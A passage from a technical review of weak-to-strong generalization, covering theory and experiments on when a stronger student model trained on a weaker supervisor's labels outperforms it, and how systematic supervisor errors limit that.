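4. The step size is small enough for the random part of the updates to stay under control.

In the limit, the PCA estimate's overlap with θ* equals its overlap with v times ρ, the overlap between v and θ*. Since ρ is at most 1, the second condition implies the first.

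The paper's version of these two conditions uses an incorrect formula for the squared overlap between the PCA estimate and the spike. It gives (δλ² − 1)/(δλ² + 1), where δ is the number of unlabelled samples per dimension, but the denominator in the standard BBP formula is δλ² + λ. The paper's formula therefore overstates the overlap for stronger spikes (λ > 1) and understates it for weaker ones (λ < 1). At λ = 5 and δ = 0.1, it gives an overlap of 0.65, while the correct value is 0.45. The argument still holds after the correction because the proof only needs some formula for the overlap, but the conditions begin to hold at different amounts of data.

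Under these conditions, the student very probably never leaves the basin. With step size s/d, its expected squared distance from θ* after T labels is at most

w·(2 − 2τ) + (1 − w)·(2φ²/μ² + 7sK/μ), where w = (1 − sμ/d)^T,

plus a term that vanishes as d grows. K is a constant that limits the size of individual gradients. The bound begins at 2 − 2τ, the squared distance at the edge of the basin, and falls toward a floor set by the supervisor's bias and the step size.

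### Whether the student beats its supervisor

The theorem bounds the student's error. Whether it also establishes amplification depends on where the supervisor is.

Suppose the supervisor's own direction lies inside the basin. A student at that direction would fit the weak labels perfectly, so the gradient G is zero there. If D is the supervisor's distance from θ*, the basin inequality becomes 0 ≥ μD² − φD, which gives D ≤ φ/μ and therefore D² ≤ φ²/μ². The bound on the student's squared distance never falls below 2φ²/μ², even with unlimited labels and tiny steps, so it can't show that the student is closer to the target than its supervisor.

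Suppose the supervisor lies outside the basin, so its overlap with the target is below τ. The second condition puts the student's starting overlap above τ, so the student is closer to the target than its supervisor before it is trained on any weak labels. The weak labels are still needed because PCA doesn't determine the sign of its estimate. Yao and colleagues keep whichever sign fits the weak labels better. Fine-tuning may then improve the estimate further, and the theorem guarantees that the student stays in the basin, but pretraining accounts for most of the student's advantage over its supervisor.

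This second case formalizes a common explanation of weak-to-strong training, that the strong model already represents the concept and the weak labels only elicit it. This explanation is reasonable for some successes, but it depends entirely on condition 2, that the most prominent direction in the unlabelled data is nearly the intended one.

### How wide the basin is

Yao and colleagues calculate the radius of the guaranteed basin for three links as 0.6, 2.7 and 6.1 degrees. Only the link with the 0.6-degree radius has the required exponent of 3, since the other two have a first- or second-order signal. A radius that doesn't shrink with the dimension is still a theoretical achievement, because a random direction in high dimensions is almost exactly 90 degrees from the target.

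These basins are tiny for a model of oversight, though, and even the widest requires a starting overlap of 0.994. The calculation for that link uses a weak spike, λ = 0.05. By the standard formula, PCA would then need about 37,000 unlabelled samples per dimension to reach that overlap, even if the spike pointed exactly at the target. The third condition also requires any supervisor inside the basin to be within half the basin's radius, about 3 degrees. A supervisor that close is hardly weak, because its yes-or-no verdicts on the sign of its projection would be right more than 98% of the time.

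The proof uses worst-case bounds, so the real basin is surely wider. Yao and colleagues say that it extends to about 50 degrees in simulation, but they fixed the overlap between spike and target at 0.65, which corresponds to an angle of 49.5 degrees. The student settled at that angle because PCA took it there. Measuring the basin would require moving the start outward until descent failed, which the experiment didn't do.

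They did measure the forces at that point, for three spike strengths.

| Spike strength λ | Student's angle from the target | Pull of the true gradient toward the target | Size of the supervisor's bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55.1° | 0.398 | 0.492 |
| 15 | about 49.5° | 0.245 | 0.288 |
| 30 | about 49.5° | 0.185 | 0.218 |

The bias is larger than the pull in every row, so these numbers don't guarantee that descent makes progress. It still may, because the bias need not point directly away from the target. Yao and colleagues instead compare the bias with the curvature μ, which is larger than the bias in the last two rows. That isn't enough by itself to satisfy the inequality, which multiplies μ by the distance to the target, about 0.84 at 49.5 degrees.

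### A path that passes close to the truth

Their other simulations are more informative. They use 200 dimensions and the link z³ − 3z. The spike is strong and there are 10,000 unlabelled samples, so PCA finds the spike almost perfectly. The supervisor's overlap with the target is 0.5.

In the first experiment, Yao and colleagues varied the overlap between spike and target and fine-tuned the student for only 30 steps. The student began to beat its supervisor when that overlap reached about 0.6. The student's starting overlap with the target was nearly equal to the spike's, so it began to succeed soon after its starting point became better than the supervisor, which agrees with the second case above.

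The second experiment ran for 2,000 steps from starting overlaps of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. At 0.7 and 0.9, the student started with lower error than the supervisor. Fine-tuning first brought the student closer to the target, but then its error slowly rose toward the supervisor's because the supervisor's direction fits the weak labels perfectly.

The initial improvement has a simple geometric explanation that the theorem misses. The starting direction and the supervisor's direction are both wrong, but in high dimensions two unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular. A student moving from one to the other therefore passes closer to the target than either if it follows a direct path and neither is far better than the other. If the two have overlaps a and b with the target, the best point on the arc between them satisfies

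overlap² = S/(1 + S), where S = a²/(1 − a²) + b²/(1 − b²).

| Student's starting overlap | Supervisor's overlap | Best overlap on the way |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.59 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.91 |

In the second row, neither the student nor the supervisor started with an overlap of 0.59. Yao and colleagues saw such a case when they varied the learning rate. A student that started with an alignment of 0.4, worse than its supervisor's, finished better than the supervisor when the learning rate was in a suitable range. At rates above about 0.01, every student ended with almost no overlap, however good its start.

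A warm start can therefore be useful even if it is no more accurate than the supervisor, as long as its errors are different and training stops at about the right time. Picking that time is difficult without true answers, since the fit to the weak labels keeps improving after the student has begun to get worse. If the pretraining data and the supervisor share a bias, the errors of the warm start and the supervisor are no longer perpendicular, and the gain shrinks or disappears.

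### Following a language model through pretraining

Yao and colleagues also tested language models from two open families with released pretraining checkpoints. The students were 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, and the supervisors were models of about one billion parameters from the same families. The task was to predict which of two responses people or an AI system had preferred, on one dataset about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. Each student made one pass through 4,000 weakly labeled examples, and the results are averages over five runs.

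On both datasets, students built on the earliest checkpoints did worse than the supervisor. With later checkpoints, accuracy rose above the supervisor's and then levelled off, though it kept fluctuating. For Pythia, students built on roughly the first 15 checkpoints did worse than the supervisor. Those checkpoints cover less than 3% of pretraining (4,000 of 143,000 steps), because Pythia's developers saved eleven checkpoints in the first 512 steps and then one every 1,000 steps.

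The curves look more like a gradual rise than the phase transition Yao and colleagues report. They write that performance "progressively improves" before it saturates. A gradual rise can also cross the supervisor's fixed accuracy, so the crossing alone isn't evidence of a phase transition. In the mathematical sense, a phase transition becomes sharper as the dimension grows. An experimenter could test for this by checking whether the rise gets steeper across several model sizes, but this study used one student size per family. The data do support the weaker claim that a student needs some pretraining before it can outperform this kind of supervisor.

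Yao and colleagues then examined what changes during pretraining. Over the first 50 checkpoints, they correlated the accuracy of the weakly supervised students with both linear probe accuracy and the ordinary pretraining loss. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, and its accuracy measures how well a single direction in those activations separates the two classes. The table gives R², the share of the variation in student accuracy that each measure accounts for.

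| Model and data | Probe accuracy | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |

The probe predicts better in three of the four cases. It would be useful if a developer could run a probe that takes little compute to learn whether weak supervision is likely to work, though training the probe also takes trusted labels. But both accuracies rise early in pretraining and then level off, so they would correlate somewhat even if neither caused the other.

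The main text says that the student was a linear head on a frozen pretrained model. If so, the weakly supervised student is itself a kind of linear probe, trained on worse labels, and we would expect a close correlation. Fitting a linear head with the usual loss is also a convex problem, so descent can't get trapped far from the best fit. The experiment would then show that pretraining turns a concept into a linear feature, which gives the concept a first-order signal. That is a good reason for weak supervision to work, but it differs from the theorem's, in which pretraining helps descent escape the region around zero overlap.

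Yao and colleagues attribute the fluctuations on the plateau to noise in the weak labels. But the probe's accuracy also fluctuates at late checkpoints, which suggests that the features themselves keep changing. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports similar changes, with language models switching repeatedly between superficial pattern-matching and real generalization even after trillions of tokens, although larger models and longer training make generalization more frequent. If the features do keep changing, the final checkpoint isn't necessarily the best student, and a developer who tries several checkpoints may do better.

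### When a better start slows fine-tuning

One might still expect more pretraining to make fine-tuning easier. Nwemadji, Loureiro and Barbier (2026), in *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning*, found a setting where it does the opposite. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a popular way to fine-tune large models cheaply. It freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction to them. In the paper's model, the student's direction is

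aθ* + uω.

The first part is frozen, and the number a, between 0 and 1, measures how much of the target the model learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning uses correct labels to adjust the number u, which starts near zero, and the direction ω, which starts at random.

For a linear link, the expected squared error is (1 − a)² − 2(1 − a)um + u², where m is the overlap between ω and θ*. The push on u is therefore proportional to (1 − a)m − u, and the push on m to (1 − a)u. Both pushes are tiny at first, and u and m can each grow only through the other. This coupling weakens as a approaches 1, so the search lasts longer. Solving the two equations gives a search about 3 times as long at a = 0.5 as with no pretraining, and about 60 times as long at a = 0.9.

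The slow student also has much less to learn, since at a = 0.9 its error before fine-tuning is 0.01, compared with 1 without pretraining. Nwemadji and colleagues found that weakly pretrained students start behind but reach the best solution sooner. The delay comes from the restricted form of the correction. If fine-tuning could change all the weights, it could lengthen the part of them that already points at the target, without searching.

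The effect can be worse for harder links. With the third-order link z³ − 3z, the search time becomes infinite, relative to its usual growth with log d, at one intermediate value of a, near 0.325. Nwemadji and colleagues avoid this by training on squared labels first and switching back to the original labels once the search is over. For a linear link, squaring the labels also reverses the main effect, so better pretraining shortens the search. Squaring doesn't help with yes-or-no verdicts, which no transformation can improve.

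They also tested small image models. They pretrained each model on one task, saved checkpoints, and then fine-tuned with LoRA on another task for 100 passes through the data.

| Pretraining task and new task | Checkpoint | Accuracy on pretraining task | Accuracy on new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, then clothing | 2 | 87.5% | 79.0% |
| | 5 | 91.1% | 80.2% |
| | 100 | 93.3% | 77.5% |
| Objects, then house numbers | 50 | 73.1% | 40.3% |
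| | 100 | 75.3% | 37.5% |
| | 200 | 76.0% | 35.6% |

The latest checkpoint adapts worst in both cases. The experiment doesn't isolate the theory's mechanism, because a model could also adapt poorly to recognizing clothing if it had become too specialized in letters. Nwemadji and colleagues relate their results to reports of "catastrophic overtraining", in which language models with more pretraining can be worse after fine-tuning.

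*High-Dimensional Theory of LoRA Fine-Tuning in a Solvable Attention Model* (2026) gives a more favourable picture. In its model, LoRA consistently improves on the frozen pretrained weights, and pretraining that fails to learn an informative representation makes the fine-tuned model worse. The two results are compatible because this one concerns the error after fine-tuning, while Nwemadji and colleagues' theory concerns how long fine-tuning takes to reach it. Methods that reuse examples might also shorten the search. A slow start could be a problem for weak oversight because developers often stop training early to avoid copying the supervisor's errors. A student still in its search phase by then would have learned almost nothing from the labels.

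### Refinement without a supervisor

A student with a warm start can also improve without further supervision. In self-training, a model trains on labels it has given to new examples. Frei, Zou and colleagues (2021) proved that this can work in *Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models*. Their data form two round clusters with centres on opposite sides of the origin, and each example's correct label is the cluster it comes from. If the initial classifier's error is below a certain constant, self-training on about d/ε² unlabelled examples brings the error to within ε of the best possible.

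When the label is the sign of the student's own projection, the loss depends only on the size of that projection, |x·θ|, and falls as the size grows. Training therefore turns the student toward a direction along which few examples lie near zero, which is the direction that separates the clusters. The loss is the same for θ and −θ and contains no information from the supervisor, so the original labels matter only through the starting point. Frei and colleagues show that order d correct labels are enough to produce a suitable starting point if the clusters are far enough apart.

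The theorem's limit on the initial error does not depend on the dimension, but it is very small. For Gaussian clusters and the usual logistic loss, it is at most about 0.08%. Like the basin of Yao and colleagues, this limit comes from a worst-case proof, and self-training probably tolerates much larger initial errors.

Unlike fine-tuning on weak labels, this process can remove a supervisor's systematic errors, because the initial classifier can come from any source and later rounds don't use it. But the intended concept has to be the one that separates the clusters. If answers split more clearly into long and short than into honest and dishonest, self-training can turn an imperfect honesty classifier into an excellent length classifier. Frei and colleagues describe an earlier result for data with such misleading features, in which self-training learned to ignore them, provided that the initial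 classifier didn't rely on them much.

Later work applies the idea to other settings. *Rethinking Chain-of-Thought from the Perspective of Self-Training* (2024) uses the theorem of Frei and colleagues to analyze language models that reason step by step. *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (2024) studies a student that relabels its own training set. The student first trains on labels that were randomly flipped with probability p, then replaces them with its own predictions and trains again. The second round provably improves accuracy under certain conditions, and the improvement grows as p approaches one half. The first round averages out random flips but not a supervisor's consistent mistakes, and a student that has learned those mistakes would repeat them in the new labels.

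## Supervisors whose errors are systematic

Averaging, message passing and retraining can all improve on poor labels because random errors mostly cancel. If a supervisor consistently applies a wrong rule, its errors don't cancel, so more labels and longer training move the student toward that rule instead of the truth.

### The same accuracy from a wrong rule

Suppose a supervisor labels each input x by the sign of x·w, where w is 72 degrees from the true direction θ*. Its label differs from the correct one, the sign of x·θ*, on 72/180 of inputs, so the supervisor is right 60% of the time. The overlap between w and θ* is cos 72° = 0.309. A student that averages the labelled inputs converges to w, and its overlap with θ* is 0.309 times its overlap with w. The table compares this student with one whose supervisor is also right 60% of the time but makes random errors.

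| Sample ratio δ | Accuracy, random errors | Accuracy, wrong rule | Agreement with supervisor, random errors | Agreement with supervisor, wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 56% | 51% | 71% |
| 10 | 65% | 59% | 53% | 88% |
| 100 | 82% | 60% | 56% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 94% | 60% | 59% | 99% |

A developer who chose between these students by how well they agreed with new labels from their supervisors would pick the worse one whenever the choice mattered. The developer couldn't detect the problem from the labels either, because a perfect supervisor would produce the same data if w were the true direction.

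The wrong-rule supervisor provides more information about the truth than the supervisor with random errors. Its direction is w = 0.309θ* + 0.951u, where u is a perpendicular direction such as answer length. The average of the labelled inputs has a component of 0.25 along θ*, compared with 0.16 when the errors are random. But it also has a component of 0.76 along u, which more data doesn't shrink.

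If we replace the length term x·u with a fresh random number for every item, the supervisor is still right 60% of the time, and its error rate at each value of x·θ* stays the same. But the student now reaches 88% accuracy at δ = 100. The original errors were harmful because the student could predict them from the input, so whether an error is systematic depends partly on what the student can represent.

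### A misconception that every rater shares

Adding raters doesn't help if they all apply the same wrong rule. Take the earlier table of scores from judges who respond to correctness v with sensitivity r and to length u with sensitivity b, where v and u are now both ±1:

Y = r vᵀ + b uᵀ + noise.

If every rater has the same misconception in the same proportion, then b = κr for some number κ, and the table becomes

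Y = r (v + κu)ᵀ + noise.

Truth and misconception have merged into one component. If κ = 1.5 and r = 1 for everyone, adding raters makes the wrong ranking more certain, because the average score of a short correct answer approaches 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and that of a long wrong answer approaches +0.5.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) models the same problem for several language models answering a question. It assumes that a model that errs either gives a wrong answer that attracts all of them or makes a mistake of its own. The chance that every model gives the same wrong answer is the "shared-error floor", which no measure of agreement can detect. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was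 right on 98.4% of the questions.

The situation improves if raters differ in how strongly they hold the misconception. Suppose half of them have κ = 1.5 and half have κ = 0.5, with equal sensitivity to correctness. Subtracting one group's average from the other's cancels correctness and leaves length, which a developer can then remove from the scores. However, the same kind of table could come from raters who respond equally to length but differ in their sensitivity to correctness, and the subtraction would then leave correctness instead. So varied raters make it possible to separate the two patterns, but their scores alone don't show which one is correctness.

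Li and Cai (2026) prove a general version in *Accuracy Is Not Value*. Adding any quantity to the truth and subtracting it from every supervisor's error leaves all the labels unchanged, so disagreements between supervisors never reveal their common error. In one of their examples, two possible truths produce identical labels and identical students, so a developer cannot tell whether the training helped, even with unlimited unlabelled data. Under one truth, a student trained by the first supervisor has a mean squared error of 4.25, worse than the supervisor's 3.25. Under the other, the student's error is 8.25, better than the supervisor's 11.25.

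Hossain and colleagues distinguish errors spread across a whole panel of AI judges from errors concentrated in a smaller group, which they call "vulnerable-subgroup failure". Their CorrFilter method gives less weight to agreement among judges with correlated errors. This can work when the errors are concentrated in a subgroup, because the other judges can contradict it.

A few trusted labels can settle what the supervisors' labels leave undetermined. In 10,000 dimensions, a student trained on only 100 correct labels would be right about 53% of the time. Suppose instead that plentiful weak labels have already revealed the directions of two supervisors who are wrong in different ways, and that the truth lies in the plane containing both. The 100 trusted labels then only have to determine an angle within that plane, and the student can reach about 96% accuracy. If the truth lies outside the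 plane, accuracy depends on how close it is to the plane. Li and Cai show that, for linear students, the number of trusted labels needed to weight m supervisors depends on at most m − 1 unresolved dimensions, however many features the student has.

Trusted labels can also show where a supervisor fails. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses a small set of them to train a network that predicts, from the weak teacher's internal activations, whether each of the teacher's labels is correct. The student then trains only on the labels predicted to be correct. This requires the trusted set to include the kinds of items the teacher mislabels.

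### The founding experiment

Burns and colleagues ran the first weak-to-strong experiments on models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, which spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. They used 22 language classification tasks, chess puzzles that required finding the best first move, and the human comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Students almost always beat their supervisors, but the performance gap recovered (PGR) varied widely.

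| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student on PGR | A method that helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 0.2 even for very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rises | Confidence loss: from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 for the smallest supervisors, up to more than 0.4 for small gaps | Falls | Training a chain of intermediate models |
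| Reward modelling | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Roughly constant | Unsupervised fine-tuning on the responses: a gain of 0.1 to 0.2 |

Reward modelling is the closest of these tasks to real oversight, and it had the worst results. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

They also found direct evidence of imitation, since students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. Random errors can't cause this with yes-or-no labels. If the supervisor's errors are random, a supervisor with accuracy p > 1/2 and a student with accuracy a agree on a fraction ap + (1 − a)(1 − p) of new items, which is at most p. A developer who has an estimate of the supervisor's accuracy can use the same comparison as a warning sign.

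When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the training examples once. The simulated student of Yao and colleagues similarly passed close to the truth on its way to the supervisor's direction. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 0.15, but finding that moment requires the true answers. Stopping based on agreement with the weak labels gained only about a third as much. On reward modelling, stopping at the best moment would have added only about 0.05.

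The confidence loss is meant to stop the student from imitating the supervisor's mistakes, and it doesn't require true answers. It adds a term that reinforces the student's confident predictions, even where they contradict the weak labels. Students trained this way copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, and some matched the true answers better than the labels they had trained on. The method slightly hurt performance when student and supervisor were close in size. Like self-training, it helps only if the student's confident predictions are closer to the truth than the supervisor's labels.

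In an appendix, Burns and colleagues tested the effect of error structure while holding accuracy fixed. They trained weak supervisors on science questions, using only some of a mid-sized model's internal features. The student was a linear classifier with access to all the features, so it could reproduce any supervisor exactly. It barely improved on these supervisors. When the labels were instead correct ones flipped at random to match the supervisors' accuracy, the student was far more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they added random errors to a restricted supervisor's labels, and the student reached about that supervisor's original accuracy. It had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as the averaging calculation predicts.

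They then flipped labels in several other patterns, always matching the weak model's error rate. When the wrong labels were on the longest prompts, the student learned the errors much faster than it learned a real weak model's errors. Results varied widely across patterns, so the accuracy of a set of labels is a poor guide to what a student will learn from them.

More encouragingly, larger students copied their supervisors' errors less, perhaps because small models' mistakes are hard for them to fit. This may not hold for human supervisors, because future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, since they learn from human text, whereas these students were not trained to predict small models. Burns and colleagues warn that their results may therefore be too optimistic, and suggest testing this by having third-grade children supervise strong models.

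Training on flawed labels can still make the right concept easier to find. On a subset of the language tasks, a linear probe trained on true labels scored 72% on the original model's activations and 78% on the model's activations after it was fine-tuned on weak labels. Full fine-tuning on true labels scored 82%. A small set of trusted labels may therefore be more useful after fine-tuning on weak labels than before.

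### What later experiments found

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, analyse a student that starts from a pretrained direction s and fine-tunes on labels from a biased supervisor w. If a penalty of strength η pulls the student back toward s, it ends near

(w + ηs) / (1 + η).

The student's error is then a weighted sum of the supervisor's error and the pretrained model's. Under the paper's assumptions, these two errors can't cancel, so the student keeps a fixed error however many labels it gets. A mixture of w and s can still be better than either, as with a warm start. If the supervisor's errors are random, fine-tuning without the penalty converges to the truth, though it needs more data than with correct labels.

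Somerstep and colleagues propose having the strong model rewrite the labels before training. In one example, the small model Falcon-7B answered questions in a pirate style but got facts wrong, such as naming John Wayne as the star of a Paul Newman film. GPT-3.5 saw several of these answers as examples and then answered the question itself, keeping the pirate style but correctly naming Newman.

In their theory, this works if the supervisor's mistakes don't resemble any other concept the strong model knows. A pirate's factual errors probably meet that condition. A common human misconception probably doesn't, because a model trained on human text is likely to represent it well. The model could then infer from the examples that it should give the popular answer instead of the true one. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) analyses three training strategies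 in a similar framework and finds that none of them meets all its criteria for success. It proposes a procedure with better theoretical properties, but calls it impractical to implement.

The data the supervisor labels can matter as much as the supervisor. *Does Weak-to-Strong Generalization Happen Under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2026) considers a teacher that learned from data in which irrelevant features, such as the background of a photograph, usually accompany the right answer. A minority of examples break the pattern, like a cow in a desert. If the student's unlabelled data contain the same share of these examples as the teacher's data, the student always beats the teacher given enough labels. If the shares differ, the student can fail to beat the teacher even with unlimited labels. In the paper's regression model, part of the student's error grows with the square of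 the difference between the shares.

For instance, suppose the minority share is 40% in the teacher's data and 10% in the student's, and the two models encode the irrelevant features in unrelated ways. The student then does worse on balanced test data whenever the majority and minority groups are far enough apart. Liu and colleagues retrained the student on the examples it was most confident about, which consistently improved results on several image benchmarks across ten pairs of models. The method needs no group labels, but like the confidence loss, it relies on the student's confidence tracking correctness.

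Using several supervisors can help if their weaknesses differ. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the student learns during training how to combine the outputs of several weak models. Goel and colleagues studied whether the similarity between student and supervisor predicts the gain from weak-to-strong training, using 12 pairs of open models on 15 language tasks. Li and Cai cite Goel and colleagues' results as evidence that complementary knowledge matters in addition to the supervisor's accuracy.

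All of these experiments use models as supervisors. There is less evidence on people, and it covers only their judgments, not students trained on those judgments. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) asked 80 participants 50 questions about how a language model's written reasoning had actually worked. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, far more agreement than chance would produce. Only 40% of those answers were right, and accuracy fell as agreement rose. A student trained on the majority answers to these 25 questions would learn 15 wrong ones, and asking another 80 people would probably not change most of them. The task is unusually hard for people, so the result doesn't estimate human error in general, but it is relevant to oversight because developers hope to supervise models partly by reading their reasoning.

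UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* treats systematic human error, from causes such as limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots, as an open problem. The remedies it proposes to study include pooling raters' answers, weighting answers by confidence, letting raters discuss, and giving them AI assistants. Pooling mainly reduces errors specific to individual raters. Confidence weighting can reduce a shared error only if people feel less sure when they make it. Discussion and assistance could do more because they can change the judgments themselves, but they could also spread a misconception to raters who didn't have it.

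### When only a minority of measurements are false

Recovery theory does have results for errors that don't average out. The nearest ones concern robust phase retrieval, where some of the measurements y = (x·θ*)² have been replaced by arbitrary values. Duchi and Ruan (2017), in *Solving (most) of a set of quadratic equalities*, minimise the average absolute error,

f(θ) = average of |(x·θ)² − y|.

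Squared error gives a huge false label a huge influence. Absolute error limits that influence, for the same reason that one extreme value can't move a median far.

Moving θ away from the truth changes the predictions on Gaussian inputs by an average size of between 2/π and 1, in units that measure how far θ has moved. If every label were correct, the loss would therefore rise by at least 2/π. A false label can remove its share of that rise and also lower the loss by the same amount, so a fraction p of false labels reduces the rise by at most 2p. The truth remains the minimum if 2/π − 2p > 0, which means that fewer than 1/π ≈ 32% of the labels are false.

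The loss is still nonconvex, so Duchi and Ruan begin with a spectral estimate that uses only measurements with below-median labels. They then solve a series of convex approximations, whose solutions converge to the exact signal extremely fast. This requires Gaussian inputs, enough measurements per dimension, and exact values for all the uncorrupted labels. The false measurements must also be selected at random. If an adversary can choose the false values after seeing the inputs, their limit falls to 25%.

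Other papers weaken these conditions. *Adversarial Phase Retrieval via Nonlinear Least Absolute Deviation* (Huang, Li and Xu, 2023) also lets the adversary choose which measurements to corrupt, and allows bounded noise in the uncorrupted ones. *Tractable Gaussian Phase Retrieval with Heavy Tails and Adversarial Corruption* (Das and Batra, 2026) also lets the adversary alter the inputs, and allows random noise that is occasionally very large.

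| Result | Who chooses the false measurements | Fraction tolerated | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duchi and Ruan, values independent of inputs | Chance | Below 31.8% | Exact recovery |
| Duchi and Ruan, adversarial values | Chance | Below 25% | Exact recovery |
| Huang and colleagues, labels \|x·θ*\| | Adversary | Below 20.4% | Exact recovery if the honest labels are exact |
| Huang and colleagues, labels (x·θ*)² | Adversary | Below 11.9% | Exact recovery if the honest labels are exact |
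| Das and Batra | Adversary | A small constant, depending on the noise | Error of order √p times the noise level |

Huang and colleagues prove that their two limits are sharp for minimising absolute error, meaning that above them an adversary can move the minimum away from the truth. Their theorems don't provide a fast way to find that minimum. Das and Batra give a polynomial-time algorithm, but its error bound doesn't shrink to zero as the amount of data grows.

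Human error meets few of these conditions. Raters are usually not adversaries, which makes the problem easier. But their mistakes cluster on particular kinds of item, so Duchi and Ruan's assumption that errors are placed at random fails. Honest human verdicts are also noisy. Huang and colleagues allow for noise in the honest measurements, as do Das and Batra, but they then guarantee only an approximate answer. All of these results also assume Gaussian inputs, and real features aren't Gaussian. The supervisor with 60% accuracy gets 40% of labels wrong, which is more than any of these results allows.

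A lower error rate would not be enough for exact recovery, which also depends on the form of the labels. In phase retrieval, each uncorrupted measurement is an exact equation that almost every wrong direction violates, so an adversary would have to change nearly all the labels to make a wrong direction fit. With yes-or-no verdicts, changing 11% of them is enough to make a rule 20 degrees from the truth fit perfectly. A developer who knows only that at most 11% of the verdicts are wrong therefore can't rule out that direction, whatever the algorithm or the amount of data.

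Graded scores don't solve the problem either when a supervisor's rule is slightly wrong, because nearly every score is then slightly wrong, and robust recovery needs a majority of accurate ones. It better suits a panel in which a few raters are careless or compromised and the others score accurately. Das and Batra describe a similar case, in which an attacker controls only a few sensors in a network.

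## When the student's features filter out the supervisor's errors

Robust phase retrieval needs most of the measurements to be accurate, and a supervisor with a slightly wrong rule provides almost no accurate ones. But a student can still beat its supervisor without working out which labels are bad, if the wrong part of the rule lies in directions that the student can't use or is slow to learn.

### An error spread over many directions

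The supervisor in the earlier example labels each input by the sign of x·w, where w = 0.309θ* + 0.951u, and is right 60% of the time. There, u was a single direction such as answer length. Suppose instead that u is spread evenly over all the directions perpendicular to θ*, and that the student can use only 1% of the directions, including θ*.

With unlimited labels, the student converges to the part of w that lies within its 1%. It keeps the whole component of 0.309 along the truth. It keeps only 1% of the squared length of the error, so the error shrinks from 0.951 to 0.095. Wu and Sahai use a classical formula for the accuracy of such a classifier,

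accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(signal / contamination) / π,

which here gives 1/2 + arctan(0.309/0.095)/π ≈ 90%. To this student, the rest of the supervisor's error looks like random label flips, and these average out.

The gain depends entirely on how much of the error falls inside the student's subspace.

| Share of the squared error inside the subspace | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% |
| 1% | 90% |
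| 10% | 75% |
| 50% | 64% |
| 100% | 60% |

In the last row the student converges to the supervisor's rule, as in the earlier example with answer length. The subspace must also contain θ*. A student restricted to a random 1% of directions would lose nearly all of θ* along with the error, and its accuracy would be about 51%.

### Students that can't copy the supervisor

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a general version of this result for numerical predictions. It says that

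student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between student and supervisor,

where all three quantities are mean squared differences. The theorem assumes that the truth is one of the functions the student can learn, and that the student finds the best possible fit to the supervisor's labels. It also assumes that the average of any two functions the student can learn is another one, which holds for a linear layer on frozen features.

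In the proof, the trained student is the point in its set of functions nearest to the supervisor. The truth is in the same set, so a small step from the student toward the truth can't reduce the distance to the supervisor. The angle at the student between the truth and the supervisor is therefore at least 90 degrees, and the inequality follows from Pythagoras. If the supervisor's error has squared size 1 and is spread evenly over all directions, a student that can fit only 1% of those directions has a squared error of 0.01 and a squared disagreement with the supervisor of 0.99. If the supervisor's error lies entirely in the student's subspace, the disagreement and the gain are both zero.

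Disagreement with the supervisor is a good sign only if the student can represent the truth. When Charikar and colleagues gave the student worse features than the supervisor, its disagreement measured how much accuracy it had lost. They also tested the theory by training a molecular model separately on the predictions of each of eight smaller ones. Under the simple inequality, a student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus their disagreement. On a dataset about how readily molecules dissolve in fat, that limit ranged from 0.90 to 1.20, but the students' actual errors ranged from 1.07 to 1.24 and exceeded it in all eight cases. A second theorem allows for such gaps when features are imperfect and data are limited. Choosing the student with the lowest predicted error still picked the best one, but the prediction requires the supervisor's true error, which a developer wouldn't know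 for work that nobody can check. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification with the usual cross-entropy loss.

A student may also be unable to copy a mistake because it treats similar examples alike. Suppose a supervisor mislabels one review but correctly labels most of its paraphrases. A student that gives paraphrases the same answer can't reproduce the mistake without getting the paraphrases wrong. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this idea into a bound. For a student that always answers neighbouring examples alike,

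student's error ≤ disagreement with the supervisor + α(1 − 3c/2),

where α is the supervisor's error rate and c measures how widely the correctly labelled examples connect to mislabelled neighbours. If c = 0, the bound is the trivial one, in which the two error rates add up.

The test used a crude supervisor that labelled film reviews by counting the words "incredible" and "horrible". A student whose only features are word counts can copy this rule exactly, which would make it no more accurate than the supervisor. The student in the test was instead a linear classifier trained on the features of a pretrained language model, and c was estimated by generating paraphrases.

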